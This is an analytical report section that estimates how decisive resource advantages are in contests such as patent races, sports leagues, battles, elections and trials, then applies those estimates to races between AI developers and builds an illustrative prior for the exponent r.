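The patent counts, the British bound and the cash figures for the more-cited drug patents are all consistent with an r between about 0.4 and 1.1 for a single discovery. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring because their biases differ.

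### Do firms really race?

A discovery rate determines who wins only if rivals are trying to discover the same thing. Cockburn and Henderson tested for this in 1994 with project-level data from ten of the largest drug companies. According to Schroth and Szalay, they found that the companies' research investments were only weakly correlated. Racing firms would normally react to each other's spending, so the weak correlation suggests that each company was mostly following its own opportunities, but it doesn't provide a value of r.

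Schroth and Szalay object that ten large firms may react more to small newcomers than to each other. In their own data, a component common to all the firms in a race accounts for as much as 47% of the variation in R&D that their model explains. But they chose firms that had succeeded in the same line of research, so a new scientific opportunity could lead all of them to spend more at the same time, even if none paid attention to the others.

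In a race with several rounds, the winner of one round is not always the favorite in the next. Lerner studied makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988 and found that firms with the most advanced drives were less likely to improve them than firms that were behind. Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found the reverse among British drug companies, where leading firms innovated more often. Both results show whether leading firms innovate more or less than others, but not how much spending affects the outcome.

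Part of the explanation may be that a leader's new product replaces its own old one, so the leader gains less by winning. Schroth and Szalay also found some evidence of this. Where the effect was statistically significant, a firm with valuable patents less than a year old was less likely to win the next race. A leader that tries less hard for this reason will lose some races it could have won. If a researcher measures the leader's wealth instead of its research spending on that project, these defeats will make resources look less decisive than they are.

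### Contests that the US Navy runs

The US Department of Defense holds research contests in which the entrants are known. Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, studied the Navy's part of a program for small businesses. The contests have three phases, according to a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights. Firms first test whether an idea is feasible, and about 40% of them go on to build a prototype. At most one firm per contest then receives a contract to deliver the product. From 2000 to 2012, about nine in ten contests ended without a delivery contract.

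These records come closer to a real contest than patents do, but Bhattacharya did not estimate r from them. The Navy did not vary the number of contestants or the rewards at random, so Bhattacharya had to assume that firms spend an extra dollar on research only when they expect a dollar in return. The results therefore share the weakness of any estimate inferred from spending. But they do take into account that firms with more valuable ideas have more reason to spend, which would probably make a simple regression of winning on spending exaggerate r.

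The study does provide evidence about luck. Outcomes were considerably more uncertain in the prototype phase than in the feasibility phase, so firms that looked strong halfway through often failed later. In Bhattacharya's simulations, inviting more contestants to the later phases raised the total benefit, after costs, by 25%. An extra contestant is worth most when nobody can tell in advance who will succeed. This evidence points towards a fairly low r, though it does not establish how low.

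Researchers have only recently begun to estimate models of R&D contests, and most of that work concerns online competitions for ideas. Those contests have many entrants and clear scores, but entrants mostly contribute time, which organizers do not usually record.

### Knowledge that builds up

In the simplest race models, a firm that has worked on a problem for ten years is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than one that started today. Doraszelski (2003) traces this to the assumption that the time until a discovery follows an exponential distribution, and contrasts such models with ones in which firms accumulate knowledge.

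Accumulated knowledge can raise r. Suppose that the discovery rate depends on current spending to the power μ and on total past spending to the power γ. If both firms start together and each spends a constant amount, their total spending after t years is x · t and y · t. The ratio of their discovery rates is then

(x^μ · (x · t)^γ) / (y^μ · (y · t)^γ) = (x / y)^(μ + γ)

Time cancels out, and r is μ + γ. If μ is 0.5 and γ is 1, a firm that has always spent twice as much as its rival wins 74% of the time, compared with 59% if knowledge did not accumulate.

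A late increase in spending has much less effect. A firm that matched its rival for ten years and then doubled its budget for one year would have spent only 9% more than its rival in total by the end of that year. If the discovery came then, there would be about a 61% chance that this firm had made it. A regression on a single year's R&D can therefore miss most of the effect of a lasting difference in budgets, or wrongly attribute that effect to the single year.

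A small lead in experience can also deter a rival from entering a race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of discovery depends on how long it has been doing research, and all firms work at the same intensity. If two firms would both lose money by racing until one succeeds, even a tiny head start keeps the follower out, because the follower knows that the leader will always be ahead and so has no reason to give up first. An observer would see the leader win every time with almost no advantage and could infer a very large r. But the model contains no differences in spending, so the result is more about the decision to enter than about the effect of spending.

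In Schroth and Szalay's data, past success had a reliable but small effect. For the most-cited patents in the late 1990s, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's earlier patents raised its chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for cash and 8.3 points for assets. But patent counts are a crude measure of knowledge, and a firm's assets probably reflect some of what it has learned.

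### Several breakthroughs, and what rivals can copy

Many products need more than one discovery. Suppose that each firm must make four breakthroughs in order, that the memoryless model applies to each breakthrough, and that firms keep their results secret. Whenever either firm makes a breakthrough, the probability that the first firm made it is x^μ / (x^μ + y^μ). The winner is whichever firm reaches four first, as in a best-of-seven series, so r is 2.19 times μ when the firms spend nearly equal amounts.

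If firms instead publish everything immediately, each breakthrough lets both start on the next one together, so only the last breakthrough decides who wins. The table compares the two cases for a firm with twice its rival's budget when μ is 0.5.

| Breakthroughs needed | Equivalent series | Chance of winning if results stay secret | Chance of winning if rivals copy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single game | 59% | 59% |
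| 4 | Best of 7 | 68% | 59% |
| 16 | Best of 31 | 83% | 59% |

A long research program can therefore be much more decisive than a race for one patent, but only to the extent that a firm can keep rivals from benefiting from its discoveries. Patents stop rivals from using an invention, but they also reveal how it works. Schroth and Szalay suggest that this disclosure may reduce the advantage of having made the previous discovery.

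Rivals can also benefit from each other's research more gradually. Suppose that a share φ of one firm's spending is as useful to its rival as the rival's own. The first firm's effective research is then x + φ · y, and the second's is y + φ · x. Near even spending, this multiplies r by

(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

If half of each firm's research also helps its rival, r falls by two-thirds. With a drop from 1 to 1/3, a firm with twice its rival's budget would win 56% of the time instead of 67%.

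Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found such spillovers: when British tax relief led some firms to do more research, other firms working on similar technologies also innovated more. These firms may not be competing for the same prize, so the finding does not determine φ for any particular race. But it does mean that a patent elasticity can overstate r even when it correctly measures the effect of a firm's own research, because part of that research also helps competitors advance.

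Bhattacharya simulated an extreme case in which the Navy made firms share their feasibility results with all their competitors. The total benefit of the contests rose by 47%, because every firm could build on the best idea. The rule would also have removed most of the advantage a firm could gain by outspending its rivals in the first phase.

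## Why the estimates differ between domains

The estimates of r range from about 0.1 for rematches in House elections to as much as 5 for battles in Western Europe in 1944. Part of that range reflects real differences in how much luck each kind of contest involves. The rest comes from what researchers counted as a contest, how they measured resources and how unequal the rivals in their data were.

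In the table, "direct" means that the researchers estimated r themselves, and the number in parentheses is the standard error. "Converted" values come from applying the Tullock formula to published results, sometimes with a guess about costs. Identification is good if chance or a government rule changed one side's resources. It is fair if a fixed schedule or a comparison of the same rivals over time removes some of the bias, and weak if the rivals chose their resources based on their chances of winning.

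| Domain and unit of contest | Resource | Source | r | Chance of winning at 2:1 | Type | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball game | Payroll | Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues | 0.16 (0.06) | 53% | Direct | Fair |
| Hockey game | Payroll | Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues | 0.74 (0.20) | 63% | Direct | Fair |
| American football game | Payroll | Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues | 0.98 (0.46) | 66% | Direct | Fair |
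| American football game | Salaries of injured players | Gregory-Smith | 2 to 3 | 80% to 89% | Converted | Good |
| Basketball game | Payroll | Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues | 1.54 (0.36) | 74% | Direct | Fair |
| Basketball game | Salary on court | Jia | 1.27 (0.03) | 71% | Direct | Fair |
| European soccer match | Market value of starting players | Yildizparlak | 0.6 to 1.1 | 60% to 68%, leaving out draws | Converted | Fair |
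| Open US House seat | Campaign spending | Erikson and Palfrey | 1.2 to 1.4 | 70% to 73% | Converted | Weak |
| House seat with an incumbent | Campaign spending | Shakhgildyan | 0.7 | 62% | Converted | Weak |
| House rematch | Campaign spending | Levitt | 0.1 | 52% | Converted | Fair |
| Philadelphia murder case | Cost of the defense (guessed) | Anderson and Heaton | 0.15 to 0.64 | 53% to 61% | Converted | Good |
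| European battle, mostly seventeenth century | Troops | Hwang | 0.70 (0.12) | 62% | Direct | Weak |
| Second World War engagement | Combat power | Hwang | 3.42 (0.68 to 0.96) | 91% | Direct | Weak |
| Division-level engagement, 1904–1991 | Troops | The Dupuy Institute | 0.9 (0.1) | 65% | Converted | Weak |
| Engagement in Western Europe, 1944 | Troops | The Dupuy Institute | 3.5 to 5 (at least 1.4) | 92% to 97% | Converted | Weak |
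| One discovery, same firms over time | R&D spending | Several patent-count studies | 0.3 to 0.6 | 55% to 60% | Converted | Fair |
| One discovery, small British firms | R&D spending | Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | At least about 0.8 | At least 63% | Converted | Good |
| One drug patent | R&D spending, inferred from cash | Schroth and Szalay | 0.2 to 1.1 | 53% to 68% | Converted | Weak |

None of the direct estimates comes from a natural experiment. The three rows with good causal identification all depend on rough conversions, so they are better evidence that resources matter than of how much they matter.

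### Games, seasons and wars

Comparing estimates for different units of contest can be very misleading, because an r of about 1.6 could describe a basketball game, a best-of-seven hockey series or a whole baseball season. But every row in the table covers a single short contest. Converting each to a best-of-seven series would multiply every r by about 2.19 and leave the ratios between them unchanged.

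Leagues play different numbers of games, so a season is a more interesting unit for comparing them. The next table applies the best-of-n formula as if two teams played each other all season.

| League | r for a game | Games in a season | Multiplier | r for a season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.16 | 162 | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| American football | 0.98 | 16 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Basketball | 1.54 | 82 | 7.2 | 11 |

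Football's exponent is about 6 times baseball's for a game but only 1.9 times for a season. On a log scale, the adjustment therefore removes almost two-thirds of that gap, but only about 15% of the gap between baseball and basketball, which falls from a factor of 9.6 to 6.8. The gap between football and basketball grows. These season figures are upper limits, because bad luck can last for many games.

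*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) puts the chance of an upset at 44% in a baseball game and 37% in a football game. Yet the best team finishes the season with the best record about equally often in both sports, 31% of the time in baseball and 30% in football. Basketball has the same upset rate as football, but its season is five times as long and its best team finishes first 45% of the time.

In war, adjusting for the unit of combat widens the gap between the estimates. The Second World War exponent of 3.42 is for engagements, which rank just below battles in the hierarchy that Hwang takes from Dupuy. If a battle consisted of three independent engagements, the exponent would rise to about 5.1, further above the 0.70 for the earlier battles.

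The best-of-n formula may also be the wrong way to model how battles decide a war. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) models a war as a tug-of-war in which each battle is an all-pay auction, and this gives a rationale for using the Tullock formula for the war as a whole. Upsets are then possible in the war even though the side that commits more to a battle always wins it.

### How well the measure captures strength

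Football's quarterback correction best isolates the effect of a poor proxy, because the games and the statistical method stay the same. The correction alone raised r from a value indistinguishable from zero to 0.98.

Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues made no similar correction for the other leagues. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) point out in *How often does the best team win* that fewer players take part at once in basketball, so injuries and rested starters probably matter more there. The basketball figure of 1.54 may therefore be too low. Jia's measure of salary on court accounts for who played and gave a lower exponent, but that regression also had a constant for each team, which may have absorbed part of the effect of salary.

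The two estimates for war differ by a factor of almost 5. One obvious explanation is that the Second World War estimate uses a better measure of strength, combat power, instead of the troop numbers used for the earlier battles. Hwang's model picks the winner in 84% of the Second World War observations but in only 68% of the earlier battles.

By a rough calculation, differences in army quality could explain about half of the gap on a log scale. The calculation assumes that r for effective strength was 3.42 in both periods, and that one standard deviation of quality in the earlier battles was a factor of 2.5, unrelated to numbers. That factor is about the advantage that the Dupuy Institute gives German divisions over Soviet ones in 1943. A regression on troop numbers alone would then give an r of about 1.6. For r to fall to 0.70, one standard deviation of quality would have to be more than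 a factor of ten. That seems implausible, especially since Hwang's constants for particular armies should already remove some of the differences in quality.

Errors in old head counts, changes in weapons and tactics, and chance may each explain part of the remaining difference. With the larger standard error, the true exponent for the Second World War could be as low as 1.5. The use of a composite measure can't explain the whole difference, because troop numbers alone gave an r of at least 3.5 for 1944.

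### Luck in basketball and baseball

Luck explains only part of the difference between the basketball and baseball estimates. Lopez and colleagues used betting odds from 2006 to 2016 to estimate each team's strength, then simulated games on neutral ground between randomly chosen teams. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball and 56% in baseball. In log odds, the better team's typical advantage was 2.9 times as large in basketball as in baseball, but the payroll exponent is 9.6 times as large.

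The slope of a regression is the correlation between its two variables, times the spread of the outcome, divided by the spread of the input. So, approximately,

r = correlation · (spread of log odds) / (spread of log payroll ratios)

Combining the simulated games with the payroll data of Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues splits the gap into three parts.

| | Basketball | Baseball | Contribution to the gap in r |
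|---|---|---|---|
| Better team's typical advantage, in log odds | 0.71 | 0.24 | 2.9 times |
| Typical gap in log payroll | 0.17 | 0.37 | 2.1 times |
| Implied correlation between payroll and strength | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.5 times |

The three contributions multiply to 9.6, apart from rounding. The split is approximate because the two studies cover different seasons and the typical payroll gaps are based on an assumed bell-shaped distribution.

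Only the first part involves luck, and it also reflects bigger differences in talent between basketball teams. The second part arises because basketball payrolls are much closer together, so each percentage point of extra payroll goes with a larger difference in strength. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues regard r as a characteristic of the sport that league regulations hardly affect. But if a payroll rule brought budgets closer together while differences in talent stayed the same, r would rise without any change to the game.

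The gap between sports therefore depends on whether r describes talent or money. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball would need playoff series of about 75 games to favor the strongest teams as much as basketball's best-of-seven series do. The best-of-n formula implies that baseball would need series of almost 700 games for payroll to be as decisive as it is in a best-of-seven basketball series.

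### Beyond the ratios in the data

Most leagues provide no direct evidence about very unequal rivals. Outside baseball, the largest payroll ratio in the data was 2.8, in basketball.

Very different formulas can fit almost equally well within a narrow range of spending. The table compares the ratio form for basketball (r = 1.54) to a difference form with the same slope at even spending, holding the two teams' combined payroll constant.

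| Payroll ratio | Richer team's chance, ratio form | Richer team's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3:1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2:1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2.8:1 | 83% | 81% |
| 10:1 | 97% | 93% |
| 100:1 | 99.9% | 95% |

The ratio and difference forms give win probabilities that differ by only two percentage points at the edge of the data. At a spending ratio of 100:1, however, the poorer team wins about once in 1,200 games under the ratio form and once in 21 under the difference form. More games between similar teams would do little to show which form is right.

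Uncertainty about r also matters more at larger spending ratios. Given the margin of error in the football estimate, a team with a payroll 20% larger than its opponent's has between a 50% and a 59% chance of winning. With ten times the payroll, the range is 54% to 99%.

Estimates may also differ because the studies' data cover different spending ratios. Shakhgildyan's curve for House races, for example, implies a higher r at large spending ratios than when spending is nearly equal. If that difference is real, a study of only races with similar budgets would produce a much lower estimate of r than a study of lopsided races.

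### Is r usually 1 or less?

Theorists usually keep r at or below 1 for mathematical convenience, and some models need even lower values. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two rivals who compete on several fronts at once. If prizes depend only on how many fronts each side wins, r must be no more than 1/2 with three fronts, or 1/4 with seven, to guarantee a single equilibrium without randomized spending. Of the four American leagues, only baseball has an r below 1/4. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) finds that the difficulty of computing such an equilibrium also depends on the size of the exponent.

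The estimates give some support to the claim that r is usually 1 or less. Most estimates for money or troop numbers in a single short contest are consistent with an r of about 1 or less, including those for payrolls in baseball and hockey, troops in large collections of battles, and R&D spending on one discovery. The same is probably true of House seats, because the estimates of 1.2 to 1.4 for open seats are likely too high.

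Basketball is an exception. The payroll estimate of 1.54 is only 1.5 standard errors above 1, but Jia's estimate of 1.27 is precise enough to rule out 1. The claim also fails for combat power, for troop numbers in Western Europe in 1944, and probably for the talent that football teams lose to injury. In these cases, either the measure is closer to effective strength or the rivals are more alike in other ways. The claim fails for most long contests too, because even baseball's r rises to about 1.6 over a season.

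An exponent of about 1 is therefore a reasonable first guess for how a bigger budget changes the odds of winning one round between dissimilar rivals. The exponent is probably higher if the resource is a good measure of capability, or if the prize depends on many rounds, with luck largely independent from one to the next.

### Which contests get studied

Researchers study contests that leave good records, and these may not be typical. Professional sports supply five of the seven direct estimates in the table, and leagues have reasons to avoid results that are fully predictable or purely random. Lopez and colleagues describe the common view that leagues earn more when results are uncertain. *Randomness in Competitions* suggests there may be an ideal amount of randomness, at which the strongest team finishes first about once every three years. A sport in which the richer team always won might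 never support a big league, in which case its exponent would not appear in the table.

Organizers can also choose how decisive a contest is. In a lobbying model described by Jia and colleagues, a government that values lobbyists' effort may prefer an r between 1 and 2 to an all-pay auction if one side has much more at stake. In such cases, r partly reflects what the organizer wants.

Researchers tend to reuse convenient data sets, as they have with elections. Shakhgildyan chose House races partly because Huang and He had used them in *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests*, so the new method could be compared with theirs. Several estimates from the same elections are less informative than an equal number of estimates from different kinds of contest.

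Publication bias is harder to judge, because the usual tests compare many estimates of the same quantity and no domain has enough comparable estimates of r. Many of these exponents are by-products of research on league rules or statistical methods, so researchers had less incentive to report a large r. But they have more reason to look for measurement problems when a result is close to zero than when it looks sensible. The quarterback correction was well justified, yet a league with a plausible exponent might never have been checked as closely.

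## Which domains say something about AI development races

For more than a decade, researchers have modeled the race to build advanced AI. Every model needs a rule for who wins, and none of the models below bases that rule on data from real contests.

### What race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each AI development team has a random level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score always builds the AI first, which makes decisiveness infinite. But the model doesn't include budgets, so it doesn't provide a value of r for spending.

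*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, also leaves out spending. It models two states racing for a risky technology. In each period, both states have the same chance of moving up to the next of three levels of knowledge, and neither can raise that chance by spending more. If both deploy the technology, the state with the more capable version gets to try to win first, and if the versions are equal, a coin toss decides who goes first. A state at the top level is certain to win if it gets to try.

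In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) change Armstrong and colleagues' model so that the state with the best performance is no longer certain to win. They use the difference form of the contest success function, in which a parameter m sets how decisive a lead in performance is. Capability runs from 0 to 1.44, and if m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance. In their main example, which has two very hostile states, publishing both sides' capabilities reduces the risk of disaster when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher.

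So the right policy depends on m, but Emery-Xu and colleagues describe m as difficult to quantify and vary it instead of estimating it. They suggest that m should be low when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when the new technology improves on an old one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. If AI follows that pattern, r will rise as the goal gets closer, so no single value will apply to the whole race.

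Other models fix the value with little discussion. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has teams share the market in proportion to their speed, which amounts to an r of 1 with speed as the input. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a difference form in which the capability gap counts for less when technological uncertainty is greater. They set that uncertainty to 0.1 in some scenarios and 0.2 in others, and the higher setting halves the effect of a gap on the log odds. Laboratory evidence doesn't provide an estimate either. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the experimenters chose the speeds themselves, moving a player forward 1.5 steps for unsafe development and 1 step for safe development.

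Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to an estimate. In the model, three labs race to build an AI that surpasses the best human experts, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by e^κ. Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. Gan chose that value so that the labs would choose to put half of their computing power into research. This is the same idea as inferring r from what rivals spend, except that Gan assumed the spending rather than observing it.

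Gan's numbers imply an exponent r of about 0.44 for research compute, because a lab that halves its research share arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, which divides its odds by 1.36. But the assumed racing speed determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of what is at stake. Gan sets that share at one half. If it were a quarter, κ would double and r would be about 0.9. This matters because labs in the model race harder when the contest is more decisive. If κ is halved, they put only 8% of their compute into research and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, while if κ is doubled, they put in 95% and the probability rises to 81%.

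### Four ways to win

Applying an exponent estimated in another domain to AI requires first defining a win. Winning could mean having the best model this quarter, being the first to automate AI research, holding a lasting lead in the market, or gaining a military advantage for one's country.

Several companies compete repeatedly for the small prize of having the best model in a given quarter, whereas the race to be first to automate AI research can be won only once. A market lead depends on customers as well as engineers, and Gan notes that customers can switch to a later model. To gain a military advantage, a country's armed forces also have to put the technology to use before a rival catches up.

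The input also needs a definition, because r could be different for a developer's total research budget, its compute and the cost of its final training run.

### The race in late 2026

The lead has passed from one American company to another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google was closer to the front than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By November 11, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*). *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it ahead for a while, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which put it in the lead.

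These changes don't show that r is low, because two companies with equal budgets and skill would each win half the time whatever the value of r.

The gap between the US and China is easier to measure in compute than in spending. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 between the countries, though several American companies share the US portion. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but we can't tell from such an announcement how much will go to research and how much to serving customers.

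The US and China are much closer in AI performance than in compute. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. The gap looks bigger when measured in time. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Mantell and Stewart found that the best model with freely downloadable weights, from any country, performed as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

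Followers can catch up because reaching a given capability takes less training compute each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 13 months without adding any compute. If its compute also grew 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide capacity additions, it would take about 9 months. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a larger annual gain for followers, between 16 and 60 times. A commenter objects that this result depends heavily on a few models that used far more compute than they needed.

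Recent figures from Anthropic also suggest that compute alone does not put a developer in the lead. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the company's strongest models may have used more.

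Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible, since a lab can use far more compute on experiments than on the training run that produces the finished model. But estimating r from training compute is risky, because training compute is a noisy proxy for research effort and outsiders have been estimating it incorrectly.

### Comparing the contests

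The table sets AI development beside the five domains with estimates.

| | Separate trials | Copying by rivals | What carries over | Does money buy the scarce input? | Resource gaps | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | Several model releases a year, but only one first automation of research | Within months | Know-how, chips, and AI that helps with research | Compute yes, good ideas less reliably | About 7:1 in compute between the US and China | Many small ones, perhaps one very large one |
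| R&D | Thousands of patents, but one race for each | Partial, since patents disclose how inventions work | Knowledge | Mostly | Often wide | Many |
| Sports | 16 to 162 games a season | Tactics, but not players | Little from game to game | Yes, within league rules | Small, except in baseball | One title each season |
| War | A few battles | Weapons and tactics | Losses and captured territory | Weapons yes, good armies less reliably | Attackers averaged about 2:1 in troops | One |
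| Elections | One vote | Messages | Name recognition | Attention, but not appeal | About 3:1 for incumbents, less in close races | One seat |
| Litigation | One verdict | Little | Experience | Lawyers, but not facts | Rarely recorded | One, which the sides can split by settling |

R&D is the closest match to AI races because AI developers do R&D. Their results accumulate, rivals learn from them, and their research budgets pay for scientists and equipment, as in other R&D. If winning means making a discovery first, such as how to automate AI research, the estimates of about 0.4 to 1.1 for a single discovery are the natural starting point.

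But those estimates rest mainly on patents, and a patent is a poor model of an AI breakthrough. It usually covers one invention by one firm and gives the winner a legal right to keep others out, whereas an AI developer has to rely on secrecy. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Secrecy also gives only partial protection once a product is released, because a rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), although analysts say it isn't the only reason the gap has narrowed.

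Copying could push r far below the patent estimates. In the extreme case that Gan considers, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so all the labs advance together and each has the same chance of winning whatever it spends, which means r is zero.

AI research also differs from drug research because each product helps make the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. If so, a small lead could grow, and early spending would be much more decisive than the patent data suggest.

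Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speedup to AI, reasoning that Anthropic would also have bought more compute for its researchers. Nostalgebraist asks whether the change was simply a training method that had already sped up OpenAI a year earlier. If so, Anthropic was catching up, which would point to a lower r. The same change in the trend can therefore support either conclusion.

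Tadepalli's argument assumes that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at a rate proportional to that product. A developer that doubles its compute but can't find more good researchers then makes breakthroughs 37% faster, so r is 0.45 and it wins 58% of races against an otherwise equal rival. If money could double both inputs, r would be 1 and the developer would win 67%. As AI systems do more of the research, developers can buy more of their labor in the form of compute, which would move r from 0.45 towards 1. The exponents are assumptions, but r would rise even if their exact values were different.

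Sports have the best data, and they resemble one part of the AI race quite well. Leading labs compete on the same benchmarks many times a year and bid for the same star employees, much as clubs do. A single game is a reasonable comparison for the contest to have the best model in a given quarter. But a league fixes the number of players, often limits payrolls and starts every game at 0–0, and a team can't copy its opponent's best player. Sports estimates are therefore a weak guide to any prize where the outcome depends on rivals copying each other or on leads that accumulate.

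War resembles an AI race in its stakes, at least for governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power. In both, no league keeps the sides even, and each side tries to weaken the other as well as strengthen itself. American export controls on chips are an example, and Ahmed lists them among the causes of China's difficulties. Still, AI developers mostly work in parallel, whereas armies destroy each other's strength. The estimates for war also measure troops or combat power rather than spending, and doubling a military budget does not buy twice as many equally good divisions.

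In the war data, a numerical advantage seems to matter most between similar armies, as in Western Europe in 1944. The leading American labs use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a given difference in resources might be more decisive between two of them than between an American and a Chinese developer. But the pattern may only reflect differences in the armies' quality that the data don't record.

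Candidates and litigants win by persuading voters or a judge. AI companies also have to persuade customers, investors and government buyers, so elections and litigation have some bearing on a lasting market lead. But persuasion has little to do with whether a research idea works. Elections share a measurement problem with AI, since investors, like campaign donors, give more to whoever they expect to win, which makes it hard to tell how much the money helped. The litigation figures are the least reliable in this report.

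The number of rivals also matters, and most of the estimates come from contests between two sides. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. If r is 0.8 and a leader has ten times the budget of each rival, the leader would win 86% of the time against one rival but only 21% against 24. That calculation treats the 24 as independent attempts, which overstates their combined chances if they all learn from the same published work.

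### One illustrative prior

A prior is a probability distribution for r, held before there is direct evidence. The prior below is for a contest between two developers to automate AI research first. The input is total research spending, and the developers are otherwise identical.

The central values of r are 0.7 for R&D, 1 for sports, 1.2 for war, 0.6 for elections and 0.4 for litigation. These are rough middles of the estimates, and the one for war is a compromise between about 0.8 for troop numbers in large collections of battles and more than 3 for well-matched armies. AI could easily differ from even the domain that is the best guide, so each domain gets a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an 80% chance that r is within a factor of three of the central value. The prior is the weighted average of the five curves.

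The first set of weights favors R&D because it is the closest match to AI races. The second suits someone who distrusts patents and thinks frontier labs resemble well-matched opponents. The third applies to a different prize, a market lead that depends largely on customers.

| | R&D as the main guide | Sports and war as the main guides | Customers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on R&D | 50% | 20% | 40% |
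| Weight on sports | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Weight on war | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| Weight on elections | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Weight on litigation | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Median r | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% range for r | 0.25 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 3 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Leader's chance at 2:1, at the median r | 63% | 66% | 61% |
| Leader's chance at 2:1, averaged over the prior | 66% | 69% | 64% |
| Leader's chance at 10:1, at the median r | 86% | 90% | 81% |
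| Leader's chance at 10:1, averaged over the prior | 84% | 86% | 80% |

The averages are the figures to use for a bet because they account for uncertainty about r. At a 10:1 spending ratio, they are lower than the figures for the median r, because a leader that already wins 86% of the time gains little if r is higher but loses a lot if it is lower.

With the first set of weights, a leader with twice its rival's budget has a 54% to 85% chance of winning over the 80% range for r. With ten times the budget, the chance is 64% to 99.7%.

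Changing the weights makes little difference, since the five central values are all between 0.4 and 1.2. Other choices matter more, such as how much of each developer's research also helps its rival. If half of it does, the formula for R&D spillovers shrinks a 2:1 spending advantage to an effective 1.25:1, and a 10:1 advantage to 1.75:1. At the first median, the leader's chance then falls from 63% to 54% with the 2:1 advantage and from 86% to 61% with the 10:1 advantage. The patent estimates don't already include this effect.

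Repeated rounds have the opposite effect. If the prize goes to whoever has the better model in most of 11 quarters, and luck is independent across quarters, a developer with a 63% chance of winning each quarter has an 82% chance of winning the prize. So whether rivals can copy and how many rounds the prize depends on should get more attention than the exact weights.

### The case for transferring nothing

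A skeptic could reasonably refuse to use any of these estimates, because the factor of three came from judgment and accounts for most of the width of the range. With a factor of ten instead, the first prior would have nearly the same median, but its 80% range would run from about 0.08 to 8. A leader with twice the budget would then win anywhere from 51% to 99.6% of the time, which is hardly more informative than having no estimate.

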